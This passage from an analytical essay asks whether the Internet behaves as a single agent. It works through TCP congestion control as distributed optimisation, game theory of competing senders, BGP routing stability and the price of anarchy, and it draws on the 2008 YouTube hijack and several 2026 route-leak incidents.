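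Riedl's measures require no intervention on the Internet, but they need a record of what each part did at each moment, and operators hold those records separately. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 45 for ten players to what would be about five billion for 100,000 networks.

A more basic problem is that the Internet has no target like the one in the game. A researcher would have to choose some quantity for the whole Internet, such as total traffic delivered, and would already be proposing a goal by choosing it. Networks also get busy and quiet together because people in the same region sleep at the same time, so the researcher would first have to remove the part of the common pattern that comes from outside the machines.

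These difficulties are much smaller for a few machines that share one line. One experimenter can own all of them, delay a packet, hold the other machines' settings fixed, and repeat the trial as needed. So congestion control, which governs how fast machines send data over shared lines, is a much better candidate for these tests than the Internet as a whole.

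## Congestion control, where separate senders solve a shared problem

Machines on the Internet did not originally slow down when a line was full. In October 1986, traffic between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Wischik's *The teleology of Internet congestion control* quotes Van Jacobson, the engineer who investigated this "congestion collapse" and proposed a remedy in 1988. He proposed that each sender raise its rate while the network seemed underused and cut it when the network dropped one of its packets. The big telecoms companies didn't believe him, since the scheme relied on users' machines to respond sensibly. But it worked, and how it works is the best technical argument for treating part of the Internet as a single optimiser.

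### How a sender finds its rate

Jacobson's rules became part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the machines at the two ends of a connection. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. The sender keeps a window, which limits how many packets can be unacknowledged at once. With a window of W packets and a round trip of T seconds, it transmits about W/T packets per second. The sender raises W by 1/W for each acknowledgement, so W grows by about one packet per round trip. When a packet is lost, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion, halves W, and then starts increasing it again.

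Current versions differ in detail. *Design Rules for Low-Latency Multipath Congestion Control* (De Vleeschauwer, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender that cuts its rate by 30 to 50 per cent after a loss, then raises it in a straight line or along a cubic curve. Newer protocols such as QUIC, an alternative to TCP, use similar techniques.

A sender has no information about who else is using the line or how much the line can carry. Even so, two senders that follow the classic rules drift towards equal shares. Suppose they share a line of 12 megabits per second (Mb/s), one sending at 9 and the other at 3, when the line overflows and both lose a packet. They halve their rates to 4.5 and 1.5, then climb at the same pace until they fill the line again at 7.5 and 4.5. After the next loss they climb back to 6.75 and 5.25. Equal increases leave the gap between them unchanged and each halving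 halves it, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5. (This assumes equal round-trip times and simultaneous losses, which real lines rarely provide.)

Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, derives the average rate from the same rules. If each packet has a probability p of producing a congestion signal, W grows by 1/W with probability 1 − p and shrinks by W/2 with probability p. The two effects balance when

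(1 − p)/W = pW/2, which gives W = √(2(1 − p)/p).

W is about 10 if the network loses one packet in fifty, and about 20 if it loses one in two hundred. The rate is W divided by T, so a quarter of the loss allows twice the rate, and a connection with twice the round-trip time gets half the rate.

### The problem and its prices

Let Uᵣ(xᵣ) be the utility that user r gets from sending at rate xᵣ, and suppose that each extra unit of rate adds less utility than the one before. A planner who knew every user's utility function and every link's capacity could choose the rates by solving this problem:

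maximise U₁(x₁) + U₂(x₂) + … + Uₙ(xₙ),

subject to the condition that, for every link j, the rates of the flows crossing j add up to no more than its capacity Cⱼ.

Nobody has that information. The network's operator doesn't know the users' utility functions, and the users don't know one another's rates or the links' limits (Akhil and Sundaresan, 2016, *Network Utility Maximization Revisited*). Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998, *Rate control in communication networks*) showed how separate senders can reach the solution without this information.

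The method gives each link a price λⱼ, which measures how much total utility would rise per unit of extra capacity on that link. A link with room to spare has a price of zero. At the best set of rates, each user's marginal utility, the gain from a little more rate, equals the sum of the prices along that user's path:

U′ᵣ(xᵣ) = the sum of λⱼ over the links that r uses.

A sender therefore needs only one number from the network, a measure of the total congestion along its own path. Routers signal this number by dropping or marking packets.

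In the simplest version of the algorithm, a sender changes its rate according to

dxᵣ/dt = κ(wᵣ − xᵣ × the total price of r's path),

where κ sets the speed of adjustment and wᵣ is a fixed weight. The first term pushes the rate up steadily. The second pulls it down in proportion to the signals that the sender receives, which become more frequent as it sends more. The rate settles at wᵣ divided by the path's price, which is the solution to the planner's problem when Uᵣ is wᵣ log xᵣ. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps rising until the system comes to rest. Here that quantity is the sum of the utilities minus a cost for congestion, and it has only one maximum.

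*A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003) applies this approach to TCP versions in use, including Reno and Vegas. It treats TCP and the routers' queue management rules as two halves of a distributed algorithm, in which TCP adjusts the rates and the queue rules adjust the prices. It also derives the utility function that each TCP version implies. For Reno, *Control of communication networks* (2008) gives the utility function K − 1/(T²x), where K is a constant. The marginal utility is 1/(T²x²), and setting it equal to the loss rate p gives x = 1/(T√p), which is the earlier square-root rule in simplified units.

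The senders solve the planner's problem only approximately. The 1998 model replaces the hard limit on each link with a congestion penalty that grows with the load. Akhil and Sundaresan note that the rates therefore settle at the solution of a relaxed problem and may exceed a link's capacity before they settle. The basic proofs also assume that signals arrive instantly, and Kelly warns that delays can make the system unstable. Garg and Young add in *On-Line End-to-End Congestion Control* that most such analyses assume every connection starts at the same moment and runs forever, while real connections come and go.

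### Three flows on two links

Take two links in a row, each with capacity 1. A long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow. All three users have the utility function log x.

Let x be the long flow's rate. Each short flow can take the remaining 1 − x on its link, so the total utility is log x + 2 log(1 − x). This is largest when 1/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 1/3 and each short flow gets 2/3. A short flow's marginal utility is then 1/(2/3) = 1.5, so each link's price is 1.5. The long flow uses both links, so its total price is 3, which equals its marginal utility at a rate of 1/3.

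| Rule for dividing capacity | Long flow | Each short flow | Total traffic | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum of logarithmic utilities | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | −1.91 |
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 | −2.08 |
| Maximum total traffic | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | Minus infinity |

The long flow gets less than an equal share because it uses capacity on two links. Moving from equal shares to the logarithmic solution cuts the long flow's rate by a third and raises each short flow's rate by a third. Kelly calls an allocation proportionally fair if no feasible alternative makes the percentage changes in the flows' rates add up to more than zero. Equal shares fail that condition, though they satisfy a stricter idea of fairness that gives absolute priority to the smallest flow.

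Maximising total traffic cuts off the long flow, because every unit it sends displaces two units of other traffic. De Vleeschauwer and colleagues reject total traffic as an objective for this reason. Garg and Young, who designed a protocol that comes close to maximising it, acknowledge that some connections may receive little or nothing. TCP generally doesn't maximise total traffic, so "carry as much data as possible" poorly describes what its senders jointly achieve.

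The optimiser model also predicts effects that are not obvious from the rules for a single sender. Suppose an operator doubles the capacity of the second link. Solving the problem again gives the long flow 0.42 and the short flow on the second link 1.58. The short flow on the first link falls from 0.67 to 0.58, although that link's capacity has not changed. The upgrade eased congestion on the second link, so the long flow grew and took capacity on the first link from the short flow there.

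### A goal or a description that fits

Wischik calls this pattern "emergent teleology" (teleology is explanation by purpose). The code specifies what one machine does after one packet, but the network as a whole behaves as if it were trying to solve an optimisation problem.

This is a fairly good case by the standard for a collective agent. A model with one goal predicts in a few lines how three separate flows respond when somebody changes a link's capacity, whereas a simulation of the code would have to follow thousands of packets. This seems to at least partly meet Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance improve prediction.

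But the objective came after the rules. Engineers put Jacobson's scheme into service in the late 1980s, and Akhil and Sundaresan describe the work of Kelly and his colleagues about a decade later as perhaps its first mathematical justification. A ball rolling into a valley also settles at the lowest point, without wanting to be there. Kelly draws a closer parallel with electrons moving through a network of resistors. Each electron moves at random, yet the resulting pattern of voltages minimises the heat produced for a given current. He notes one difference, that people can choose the rules of a communication network.

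Finding an objective that fits a system is also fairly easy. In *Control Reconfiguration of Dynamical Systems for Improved Performance via Reverse- and Forward-engineering*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) work backwards from a system's equations to a problem it solves. They state that a linear system can be interpreted as a standard optimisation procedure if it is stable and meets two technical conditions, one of which rules out spiralling towards its resting point. Some models of Internet congestion control meet these conditions, but so do some controls for heating and ventilation. Several optimisation problems may fit the same system, so the equations don't determine which one is the goal.

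Kelly's own results illustrate this. One way of approximating the loss along a path gives TCP a utility function built from an arctangent, while another gives a different function. Dropping a factor that hardly matters when losses are rare gives the simpler Reno formula. Kelly remarks that the precise forms interest him less than the model's tractability.

The Reno formula also divides by T², so it gives less weight to connections with long round trips, which is odd for a goal. In the two-link example, three Reno flows with equal round-trip times would settle at 0.41 for the long flow and 0.59 for each short one. If the long flow's round trip were twice as long, it would get only 0.26. It is unlikely that anyone wanted to give distant users less weight. The effect comes from the timing of acknowledgements, which a sender uses as its clock.

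An intervention of the kind Kenton and colleagues propose supports the same conclusion. Suppose radio interference destroys one packet in fifty, however lightly a link is loaded. Slowing down would no longer help, but a classic TCP sender would still halve its window after each loss and average about 10 packets per round trip, even on an empty link. Like the thermostat wired to a boiler that cools the room, the sender would not adapt. The engineers would, as they did after 1986, so the better candidate for an agent here is the senders together with the people who write their code. For future work, Wischik likewise proposes that engineers first decide which teleology they want and then invent code that produces it.

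Proposition 16, the result about groups whose parts follow fixed rules, is relevant to the same question, though applying it to TCP is an inference that goes beyond the published proof. A sender's code stays the same when someone changes a link's capacity, another sender's code, or a router's rule for dropping packets. If we count the current window as an input to that code, each sender has a fixed rule. A one-actor model that kept every acknowledgement and loss and passed the strong form of the test would then describe at most a trivial agent.

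The optimiser in the planner's problem keeps much less information. It works with average prices, so it treats two different sequences of losses with the same average as the same input. The proposition doesn't cover models that merge inputs in this way, so the optimiser could still be a non-trivial agent. But any apparent change in its policy could come from the merging alone, as with the router that handles video and email.

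### Three connections against one

The planner's problem adds up the utilities of users, but TCP divides capacity among connections. Suppose two people share a 12 Mb/s line. With one connection each, they get 6 Mb/s each. If the first person's software opens three connections, each of the four connections gets 3 Mb/s, so the first person gets 9 Mb/s. Kelly discusses MulTCP, a research protocol that gains much the same advantage by making one connection behave like several.

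| | Second user opens one | Second user opens three |
|---|---|---|
| **First user opens one** | 6 and 6 | 3 and 9 |
| **First user opens three** | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

A user gets 3 Mb/s more by opening three connections instead of one, whatever the other user does. If both open three, each user is back at 6 Mb/s, but each connection runs at 2 Mb/s instead of 6. By the square-root rule, a connection slows to a third of its rate only when the loss rate is nine times as high, so both users get their old speed but lose far more packets.

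A single optimiser that gave the two users equal logarithmic utilities would keep them at 6 Mb/s each, so that model fails as soon as one of them opens more connections. Treating TCP as maximising a sum over connections, or giving the first user's utility a weight of 3, produces the correct split of 9 and 3 Mb/s. But then the objective changes whenever a user changes the software's settings, and the modeller has to infer the change from the behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

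The 1998 theory already covers part of this problem. In one version, users choose their own weights and pay for them, and the rates then maximise the sum of the users' real utilities. This result assumes that each user takes the price as given and ignores their own effect on it. Kelly considers that assumption reasonable when there are many users, and says that relaxing it raises questions for game theory. On today's Internet, users can raise their weight by opening another connection, without a corresponding charge.

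De Vleeschauwer and colleagues try to remove the incentive by giving each user one utility, however many flows that user opens. They consider users who send over several paths at once and find that the optimum requires coordination between the network's nodes, which is very hard in practice. They therefore let the nodes act independently and coordinate only the flows that belong to one user. In one of their simulated networks, the optimum gave three users equal rates. Without coordination, the user with two paths got a higher rate than the other two. Coordinating that user's flows brought the rates closer together but didn't make them equal.

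Problems also arise when senders sharing a line use different algorithms. Data Centre TCP, a variant for networks inside data centres, reacts to frequent marks on packets and keeps queues short. *DualQ Coupled AQMs for Low Latency, Low Loss and Scalable Throughput (L4S)*, a 2018 draft for the IETF by De Schepper, Briscoe and colleagues, warns that this variant is so aggressive that existing TCP algorithms sharing a line with it get almost no capacity. Operators could therefore use it only in places such as private data centres, where they controlled every machine. The draft specifies a way for routers to let such algorithms coexist with ordinary TCP. According to De Vleeschauwer and colleagues, a successor for the open Internet, called Prague, was still being defined at the IETF in 2026.

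Kelly proves that two groups of senders with different rules can still maximise a single objective, the sum of their utility functions, provided that both respond to the same congestion signals. But those functions reflect the senders' algorithms rather than what their users want. Two people who equally want to watch the same film would have different utility functions if their computers ran different algorithms.

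### Of which game is TCP the equilibrium?

If a more aggressive sender does better, it is puzzling that most senders still use TCP. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou raised this puzzle in 2001 when he asked, "Of which game is TCP/IP congestion control the Nash equilibrium?" (quoted in Avramopoulos 2012, *Architectural innovation*).

It can't be a single round of the game in the table above, because there the equilibrium is for both users to open three connections. Avramopoulos considers a many-player prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat indefinitely. In each round, every player either uses TCP or sends without any congestion control. A player always does better in that round by dropping congestion control, whatever the others do. But if everyone drops it, the line suffers congestion collapse and everyone does worse than if all used TCP.

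Repetition allows players to make their cooperation conditional. Suppose that two players each get 6 per round while both use TCP, that a lone defector gets 11, and that each gets 1 when neither uses it. Suppose that a player values the next round at α times the present one, with α between 0 and 1, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperating forever is worth 6/(1 − α), while defecting now is worth 11 + α/(1 − α). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if α is 0.5 or more, so for players this patient, using TCP for as long as the other player does is a Nash equilibrium. Using TCP unconditionally is not an equilibrium, because the other player could defect without penalty.

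In *On incremental deployability* (2018), Avramopoulos again proposes a repeated game as the answer and calls his model a plausible explanation. He also describes TCP congestion control as the core of a worldwide institution for sharing capacity, much as villagers might share a pasture. The 2012 version covered only similar transfers of unknown length that compete for one link, and was not presented as a general theory.

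The weak point is the punishment, because TCP itself contains no threat to retaliate. A sender that loses packets slows down no matter who caused the loss, and it cannot identify the culprit. To punish a defector, somebody would have to notice the defection and switch to different software. Avramopoulos concludes that the players must have a theory of mind, meaning they reason about what others will do. This might be true of the large companies that deliver content and choose their own protocols. It is less plausible for most users, who probably keep whatever came with their operating system and never consider the alternatives. Habit and default settings could explain much of TCP's stability without any equilibrium of threats.

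The repeated game also has an equilibrium in which nobody uses congestion control. If all the others always defect, a player who adopted TCP alone would only lose by it, so the players could remain stuck there, like the two operators who both keep the old protocol. If Avramopoulos is right, the orderly sharing of a line therefore depends on what its users expect of one another, and their choices happen to maximise the sum of their utilities while those expectations last.

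## Routing between networks with separate owners and aims

Congestion control determines how fast a sender transmits, but the route its packets take depends on the companies that own the lines. Many of these companies compete with one another, and a message from Oslo to Lima may cross several networks whose owners have never discussed how to carry it.

The Internet is made up of autonomous systems. Each is a network, or a group of networks, under one operator that sets its own routing policy. The operator may be a university, a large company or an Internet service provider (ISP), which sells others a connection to the Internet. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) estimated that at least 11,500 autonomous systems existed in spring 2001. The ISP Column (2025) counted 83,739 on 8 May 2025, about seven times as many. The current number is probably not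 much higher, since APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) reports that the strong growth of the Internet's first thirty years is absent from recent data.

Christos Papadimitriou argued in 2001 that the Internet's most novel and defining feature is its socio-economic complexity. Many parties with different economic interests build, run and use it, whereas other computer systems have an owner who decides what they are for. In *The Emergent Science of the Internet and the Worldwide Web*, lecture slides from a few years later, he called the Internet the first computational artefact that has to be studied through observation, measurement and falsifiable theories, as scientists study the brain or the market. If he is right, the design stance is of limited use for understanding the whole Internet, because engineers designed the protocol but nobody designed the combination of policies that operators run on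 it.

This makes routing the strongest case for describing the Internet as a collection of agents. The agents are the operators, with their staff and machines, since a router alone only follows its configuration. An operator probably passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would change its policy if one of its lines became more expensive. There are fewer such agents than autonomous systems, though, because many ISPs run several systems.

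### How a network chooses a route

Autonomous systems exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). They announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. For example, 192.0.2.0/24 covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. The number after the slash is how many leading bits the addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block.

A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that adopts the route may announce it in turn, adding its own number to a list of the networks along the way. A network discards any announcement that already lists its own number, because the route would loop.

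An operator's import policy determines which announced routes its routers consider and assigns each a "local preference", a number that neighbouring networks never receive. The routers pick the route with the highest local preference and compare route lengths only if there is a tie. The operator's export policy then determines which neighbours receive an announcement of the chosen route. An operator can therefore send traffic through five networks when a route through two is available, perhaps because a paying customer is on the longer route, and it doesn't have to explain the choice to anyone.

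Each network announces to its neighbours only the routes it has chosen and is willing to share, so the routes available to an operator depend on other operators' decisions.

### Three networks that never settle

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Each network has a ranked set of permitted paths to the same destination. An assignment gives every network a path. A network's choices are then the permitted paths it can form by adding itself to the front of a neighbour's assigned path. The assignment is stable if every network has the highest-ranked of its choices. The stable paths problem is to find a stable assignment, and the paper shows that BGP can be understood as a method by which separate networks search for one.

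Some sets of preferences have no stable assignment of routes. Griffin and colleagues give an example with four networks and a destination, but three networks in a ring are enough. Gao and Rexford describe a similar ring.

Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the destination. Network 1's operator prefers to go through network 2 if network 2 is using its own direct link. On the same condition, network 2's operator prefers to go through network 3, and network 3's operator through network 1. The operators reject all longer routes.

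Each network then goes direct exactly when the next one doesn't. If network 1 goes direct in a stable assignment, network 2 must not, so network 3 must, so network 1 must not, which is a contradiction. If network 1 doesn't go direct, network 2 must, so network 3 must not, so network 1 must, which is also a contradiction. There is no stable assignment, and the networks keep changing their routes:

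| Network that changes | Reason | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Starting position | Direct | Direct | Through 1 |
| 1 | Network 2 is going direct | Through 2 | Direct | Route lost |
| 3 | Its route through 1 has gone | Through 2 | Direct | Direct |
| 2 | Network 3 is going direct | Route lost | Through 3 | Direct |
| 1 | Its route through 2 has gone | Direct | Through 3 | Direct |
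| 3 | Network 1 is going direct | Direct | Route lost | Through 1 |
| 2 | Its route through 3 has gone | Direct | Direct | Through 1 |

After six changes, the networks are back where they started, although every change improved the position of the network that made it.

A common way to describe a system as one agent is to find a function that gives each outcome a number and increases with every change the system makes. No such function Φ exists for the three networks, because it would have to be higher after the sixth change than at the start, and the combination of routes is the same at both points. The senders in the simple model of congestion control do have such a function, which is why the optimiser description fits them much better.

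The ring can be described as one agent that prefers to keep cycling if we rank whole histories instead of combinations of routes. This description has the same defect as a constant utility function, because some ranking of histories fits any behaviour. A single actor in control of all three networks could choose a combination that worked and keep it.

Avramopoulos makes this point more generally. Economists usually require a rational agent's preferences to be transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The moves that a group's individual members would make from one state to another need not be transitive, and he concludes that a group of rational individuals is not necessarily rational as a group. He describes BGP as computing a "sink equilibrium", a set of states in which every individually profitable change leads to another state in the set. The six combinations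 in the table form one, because in each only one network has a reason to change, and its change leads to the next combination.

Griffin and colleagues call the pattern behind such rings a dispute wheel, a circle of networks in which each has its own path to the destination and ranks some path through the next network at least as highly. They prove that preferences without a dispute wheel have exactly one stable assignment, that the networks reach it whatever order their messages arrive in, and that they still settle if links fail. One of their examples with a dispute wheel has a stable assignment but can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. Another is stable until a single link fails, and then has no stable assignment. Even with complete knowledge of everyone's preferences, deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every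 case.

The ring shows what can happen under BGP, but ordinary routing is much more stable. Griffin and colleagues didn't know whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability that others had measured, and Gao and Rexford wrote in 2001 that Internet routing had not yet failed to converge. Avramopoulos wrote in 2018 that harmful oscillations occasionally occur in practice.

### Contracts that produce stability

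Gao and Rexford argue that a central registry to check every network's policies for conflicts would be impractical, because many ISPs would not reveal their policies or keep them up to date, the check is NP-complete, and a link failure could create a conflict that the check had missed. They look instead at the contracts between networks.

In one common contract, a customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the Internet. In the other, two networks become peers and carry traffic between their customers without charging each other. An operator normally announces all its routes to its customers, who pay for them. To providers and peers, it announces only its own addresses and those of its customers. If it announced one provider's routes to another provider, it would carry traffic between them without being paid, and would probably have to pay both of them for that traffic.

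Gao and Rexford prove that routing settles down if every operator follows these export rules and two further conditions hold:

- The contracts form a hierarchy, so that no network is, directly or through a chain of contracts, a provider of its own provider.
- Every operator prefers a route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider.

The proof goes through the hierarchy twice. On the way up, each network that can reach the destination through a customer picks its best customer route. Its customer routes depend only on networks below it, which have already settled, and it prefers them to any other route it may receive later. On the way down, each remaining network chooses among routes from its peers and providers. Its providers have already settled, and its peers offer it only customer routes, which were fixed on the way up. The result holds from any starting position, as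 long as every network keeps getting a turn to update its route, and still holds after networks or links are removed.

These conditions rule out the three-network ring. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, network 1 may prefer the route through network 2 to its direct link only if network 2 is also its customer. Likewise, network 3 would have to be a customer of network 2, and network 1 a customer of network 3. Such a circle is not allowed in the hierarchy. If the destination is a provider of all three, network 2 may announce its direct route only to its customers, so network 1 would have to be a customer of network 2. Likewise, network 2 would have to be a customer of network 3, and network 3 a customer of network 1, which is also a forbidden circle.

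Nobody has to coordinate this, because operators have a financial reason to comply. An ISP doesn't pay its customers to carry traffic, so a customer route is usually the cheapest. Gao and Rexford suggest that these existing practices, which BGP doesn't require, might explain why the Internet had avoided persistent oscillation.

### Whether stability is a shared goal

Under the Gao-Rexford conditions, the networks settle into one predictable set of routes, and settle again after a cable breaks. This is a bit like the thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees, so stability might seem to be the goal of the whole system.

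Any finite system that must eventually stop can be given a score that rises with every change, so the existence of such a score is poor evidence of a goal. Suppose the networks change their routes one at a time and must eventually stop, whichever of them moves next. We can score each combination of routes as minus the largest number of changes that could still follow, and every change then raises the score. The same method works for a game of noughts and crosses. The ring has no such score, which is much better evidence against a goal.

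The networks also don't need to agree on what makes a route good. Griffin and colleagues construct a stable example in which network 1 prefers the path 1-2-3-0 to the path 1-0, and network 4 prefers 4-3-1-0 to 4-3-0. Suppose that both were minimising the same cost, such as distance, and write c(1,2) for the cost of going from 1 to 2. Their preferences would then require

c(1,2) + c(2,3) + c(3,0) ≤ c(1,0) and

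c(3,1) + c(1,0) ≤ c(3,0).

Adding these inequalities and cancelling terms gives c(1,2) + c(2,3) + c(3,1) ≤ 0, so the loop 1-2-3-1 would have a total length of zero or less, which is impossible for any measure of distance. The networks still settle on stable routes, so stability doesn't show that they share a standard.

Outside the Gao-Rexford conditions, networks can also settle on an outcome that nobody wanted. If two networks each prefer to reach a destination through the other, there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one network gets its preferred route while the other goes direct. The ISP Column's *BGP Wedgies* (2004) describes configurations that operators set up to produce one outcome but that have other, equally stable ones. Those other outcomes would be just as good as the intended one if stability were the goal.

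A better test is to change the incentives and see whether the operators still protect stability. Griffin and colleagues note that rules that make economic sense for independent ISPs may not hold between autonomous systems owned by the same company. The operators' behaviour therefore seems to follow ownership and payment, and stability results from that behaviour. Many operators surely also want a stable Internet, but a goal that each member has is not automatically a goal of the group, as the example of the two operators stuck with an old protocol showed.

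### The price of anarchy

Even a stable outcome can be worse than what a central planner would have chosen. Papadimitriou and Elias Koutsoupias proposed measuring the difference by a ratio, the price of anarchy:

price of anarchy = cost of the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest possible total cost.

The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns connected by two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

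The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver can gain by choosing the wide one. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, x is 1, and the average journey takes one hour. A planner who sent a share x down the narrow road would get an average of

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is smallest when x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take half an hour, so the average is 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The planner's arrangement would not last if drivers could choose for themselves, because those on the wide road would save time by switching.

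Papadimitriou gives a stranger example with the same ratio. Drivers can choose between two routes. One has a one-hour road followed by a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and the other has the same kinds of road in reverse order. A shortcut that takes no time lets drivers use both x-hour roads instead of the one-hour roads. In equilibrium they all do so, and the journey takes two hours. If the shortcut were closed, they would split equally between the two routes and the journey would take an hour and a half. He also cites a proof by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in a network where delays rise linearly with traffic.

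The price of anarchy is a ratio that describes the same system as many agents who each choose for themselves (the numerator) and as one agent who chooses for everybody (the denominator). The second agent is imaginary, and the person calculating the ratio decides its goal. In Pigou's example, suppose that goal is to make the slowest driver's trip as short as possible. The wide road always takes an hour, and the other road takes an hour if everyone uses it, so the slowest trip can't be shorter than an hour. Selfish drivers already achieve this, so the price of anarchy is 1. We therefore can't use the ratio to find out what the Internet is trying to do, because somebody has to choose a goal before calculating it.

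The ratio also doesn't measure real routing. Unlike Pigou's drivers, who choose their own roads, an ordinary Internet user can't choose which networks carry a packet. The three-network ring has no equilibrium to put in the numerator unless the operators choose their routes at random.

Separate owners can sometimes be paid to produce the planner's result, which is what a single owner would choose. In one scheme that Papadimitriou describes, a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure, the buyer pays the owner of each link on the cheapest route the link's declared cost plus a bonus equal to how much more the best route without that link would cost. No owner gains by lying about costs under this rule. But suppose the cheapest route has five links that cost 1 each, and the only alternative costs 10. Each link's bonus is 10 − 5 = 5, so the buyer pays 6 per link, or 30 for a route that costs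 5 to run. Papadimitriou cites an estimate that the overpayment would average only about 30 per cent on the actual map of autonomous systems, where alternatives are presumably closer in cost. Even so, the scheme would be unnecessary if the owners already had a common goal.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, February 2008

On 24 February 2008, a decision to block YouTube in Pakistan diverted YouTube traffic around the world. RIPE NCC, the Internet address registry for Europe and neighbouring regions, reconstructs the event in *YouTube Hijacking*, using a service that records BGP announcements at many points.

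YouTube was announcing the prefix 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. Its website used three of them, all in the smaller block 208.65.153.0/24. When a router has routes for two overlapping blocks, it uses the route for the smaller one, even if the other route is shorter.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the /24, a block of 256 addresses, and its provider PCCW Global passes this on | Routers that accept the route send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
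| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | The two routes compete, and Pakistan Telecom still attracts some of the traffic |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as separate blocks of 128 | Routers that receive these send the traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears an extra time in its route | The route looks longer, so more routers prefer YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The hijack ends |

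If we describe the Internet as one agent, it misrouted YouTube's traffic, but it is hard to say what its mistake was. The routers correctly applied the rule about smaller blocks and delivered packets to a network that had offered to take them. The offer was illegitimate because the addresses were YouTube's, but BGP itself doesn't check who is entitled to an address. The one-agent description also predicts the recovery badly. A system whose goal was to deliver packets to the right place should have reacted to the failure, but for 80 minutes there was no competing route of the same size, and the recovery then came from two particular companies.

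If we describe the Internet as a collection of agents, we can say that one operator announced a false route and others accepted it. This explains the sequence of events much better and suggests which interventions would have helped. Pakistan Telecom could probably have blocked the site with a route that stayed inside its own network. PCCW Global could have refused the announcement, and an account on CircleID stresses that the company didn't validate what its customer had sent. RIPE NCC notes that operators can stop such announcements from spreading by configuring their routers properly. The other networks "accepted" the route only in a weak sense, because their routers did so automatically under policies people had set earlier.

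For YouTube, the Internet was an environment that failed. YouTube's original announcement stayed in place and its reach hardly changed, but other networks began to treat YouTube's addresses differently. YouTube noticed this and responded, first by matching the false announcement and then by announcing smaller blocks. The environment also limited what YouTube could do. When RIPE NCC later checked one of the blocks of 128 addresses, only 21 of the networks that supplied RIPE NCC with routes had a route to it, against 105 for the /24 and 112 for the original block. For a viewer in Oslo, the boundary between agent and environment is different, because YouTube is itself part of the environment that failed.

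All three descriptions fit the recorded times and announcements, but the first treats a misdelivery as the behaviour to be explained, the second an announcement and the third YouTube's response. The records show which routes networks announced, but RIPE NCC says they can't show how many sites had their YouTube traffic diverted. RIPE NCC and CircleID disagree slightly about how the incident ended. CircleID reports that PCCW Global disconnected Pakistan Telecom just before 21:00, while RIPE NCC reports that other Pakistani networks' routes continued to pass between the two companies.

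### Leaks and hijacks in 2026

A network can do something its own engineers did not intend. On 22 January 2026, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites, announced routes it should have kept to itself. Cloudflare's own report, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026), explains how this happened. Engineers wanted to stop a router in Miami from announcing addresses that belonged to a data centre in Bogotá. They removed the list of those addresses from a policy but left the rest of the policy in place. Without the list, the policy accepted for announcement every route that Cloudflare was passing around internally for IPv6, the newer of the Internet's two address systems.

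An automated system applied the change at 20:25 UTC. The router then offered its providers and peers routes to other companies, such as Meta, that Cloudflare only peered with. This broke the export rule that Gao and Rexford rely on. Traffic that should have gone elsewhere arrived in Miami and congested Cloudflare's lines. At the peak, the company's filters dropped about 12 gigabits per second. Staff began to investigate at 20:40 and reversed the change by hand at 20:50.

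Other networks had good reason to attribute the announcement to Cloudflare, because it came from inside Cloudflare's boundary. But it served none of Cloudflare's goals, and nobody there had decided to make it. If we draw the boundary around the engineers alone, the automated system becomes part of their environment, and their own actions were to notice a fault and correct it within 25 minutes. Although the operator as a whole doesn't choose all its outputs, it still looks like an agent, because it adjusted its behaviour once the results went against its aims.

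Outsiders have to infer an operator's goals from the routes it announces. After CANTV, Venezuela's state-run ISP, leaked routes on 2 January 2026, shortly before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, a newsletter suggested that someone might have been collecting intelligence. Herdes argues against this in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*. An operator with that goal would have made its route attractive, but CANTV had listed its own network number many times, which made the route look long. CANTV was also already a provider of the network whose addresses were involved, so it had little need to divert that traffic. And it had leaked routes in eleven events since the start of December. Herdes concludes that careless policies are the more likely cause, but admits that nobody can be certain. This argument applies Dennett's intentional stance to a single network. The stance helps here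 because we can predict what an operator with that goal would do, and the records contradict those predictions.

Another case from 2026 was deliberate. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* describes an attacker who took over addresses used by the software company Softaculous, obtained a security certificate in its name, and sent a malicious update to some of its customers. As in 2008, the false route covered a smaller block than the genuine one, and routers handled it the same way they would have handled an accidental one.

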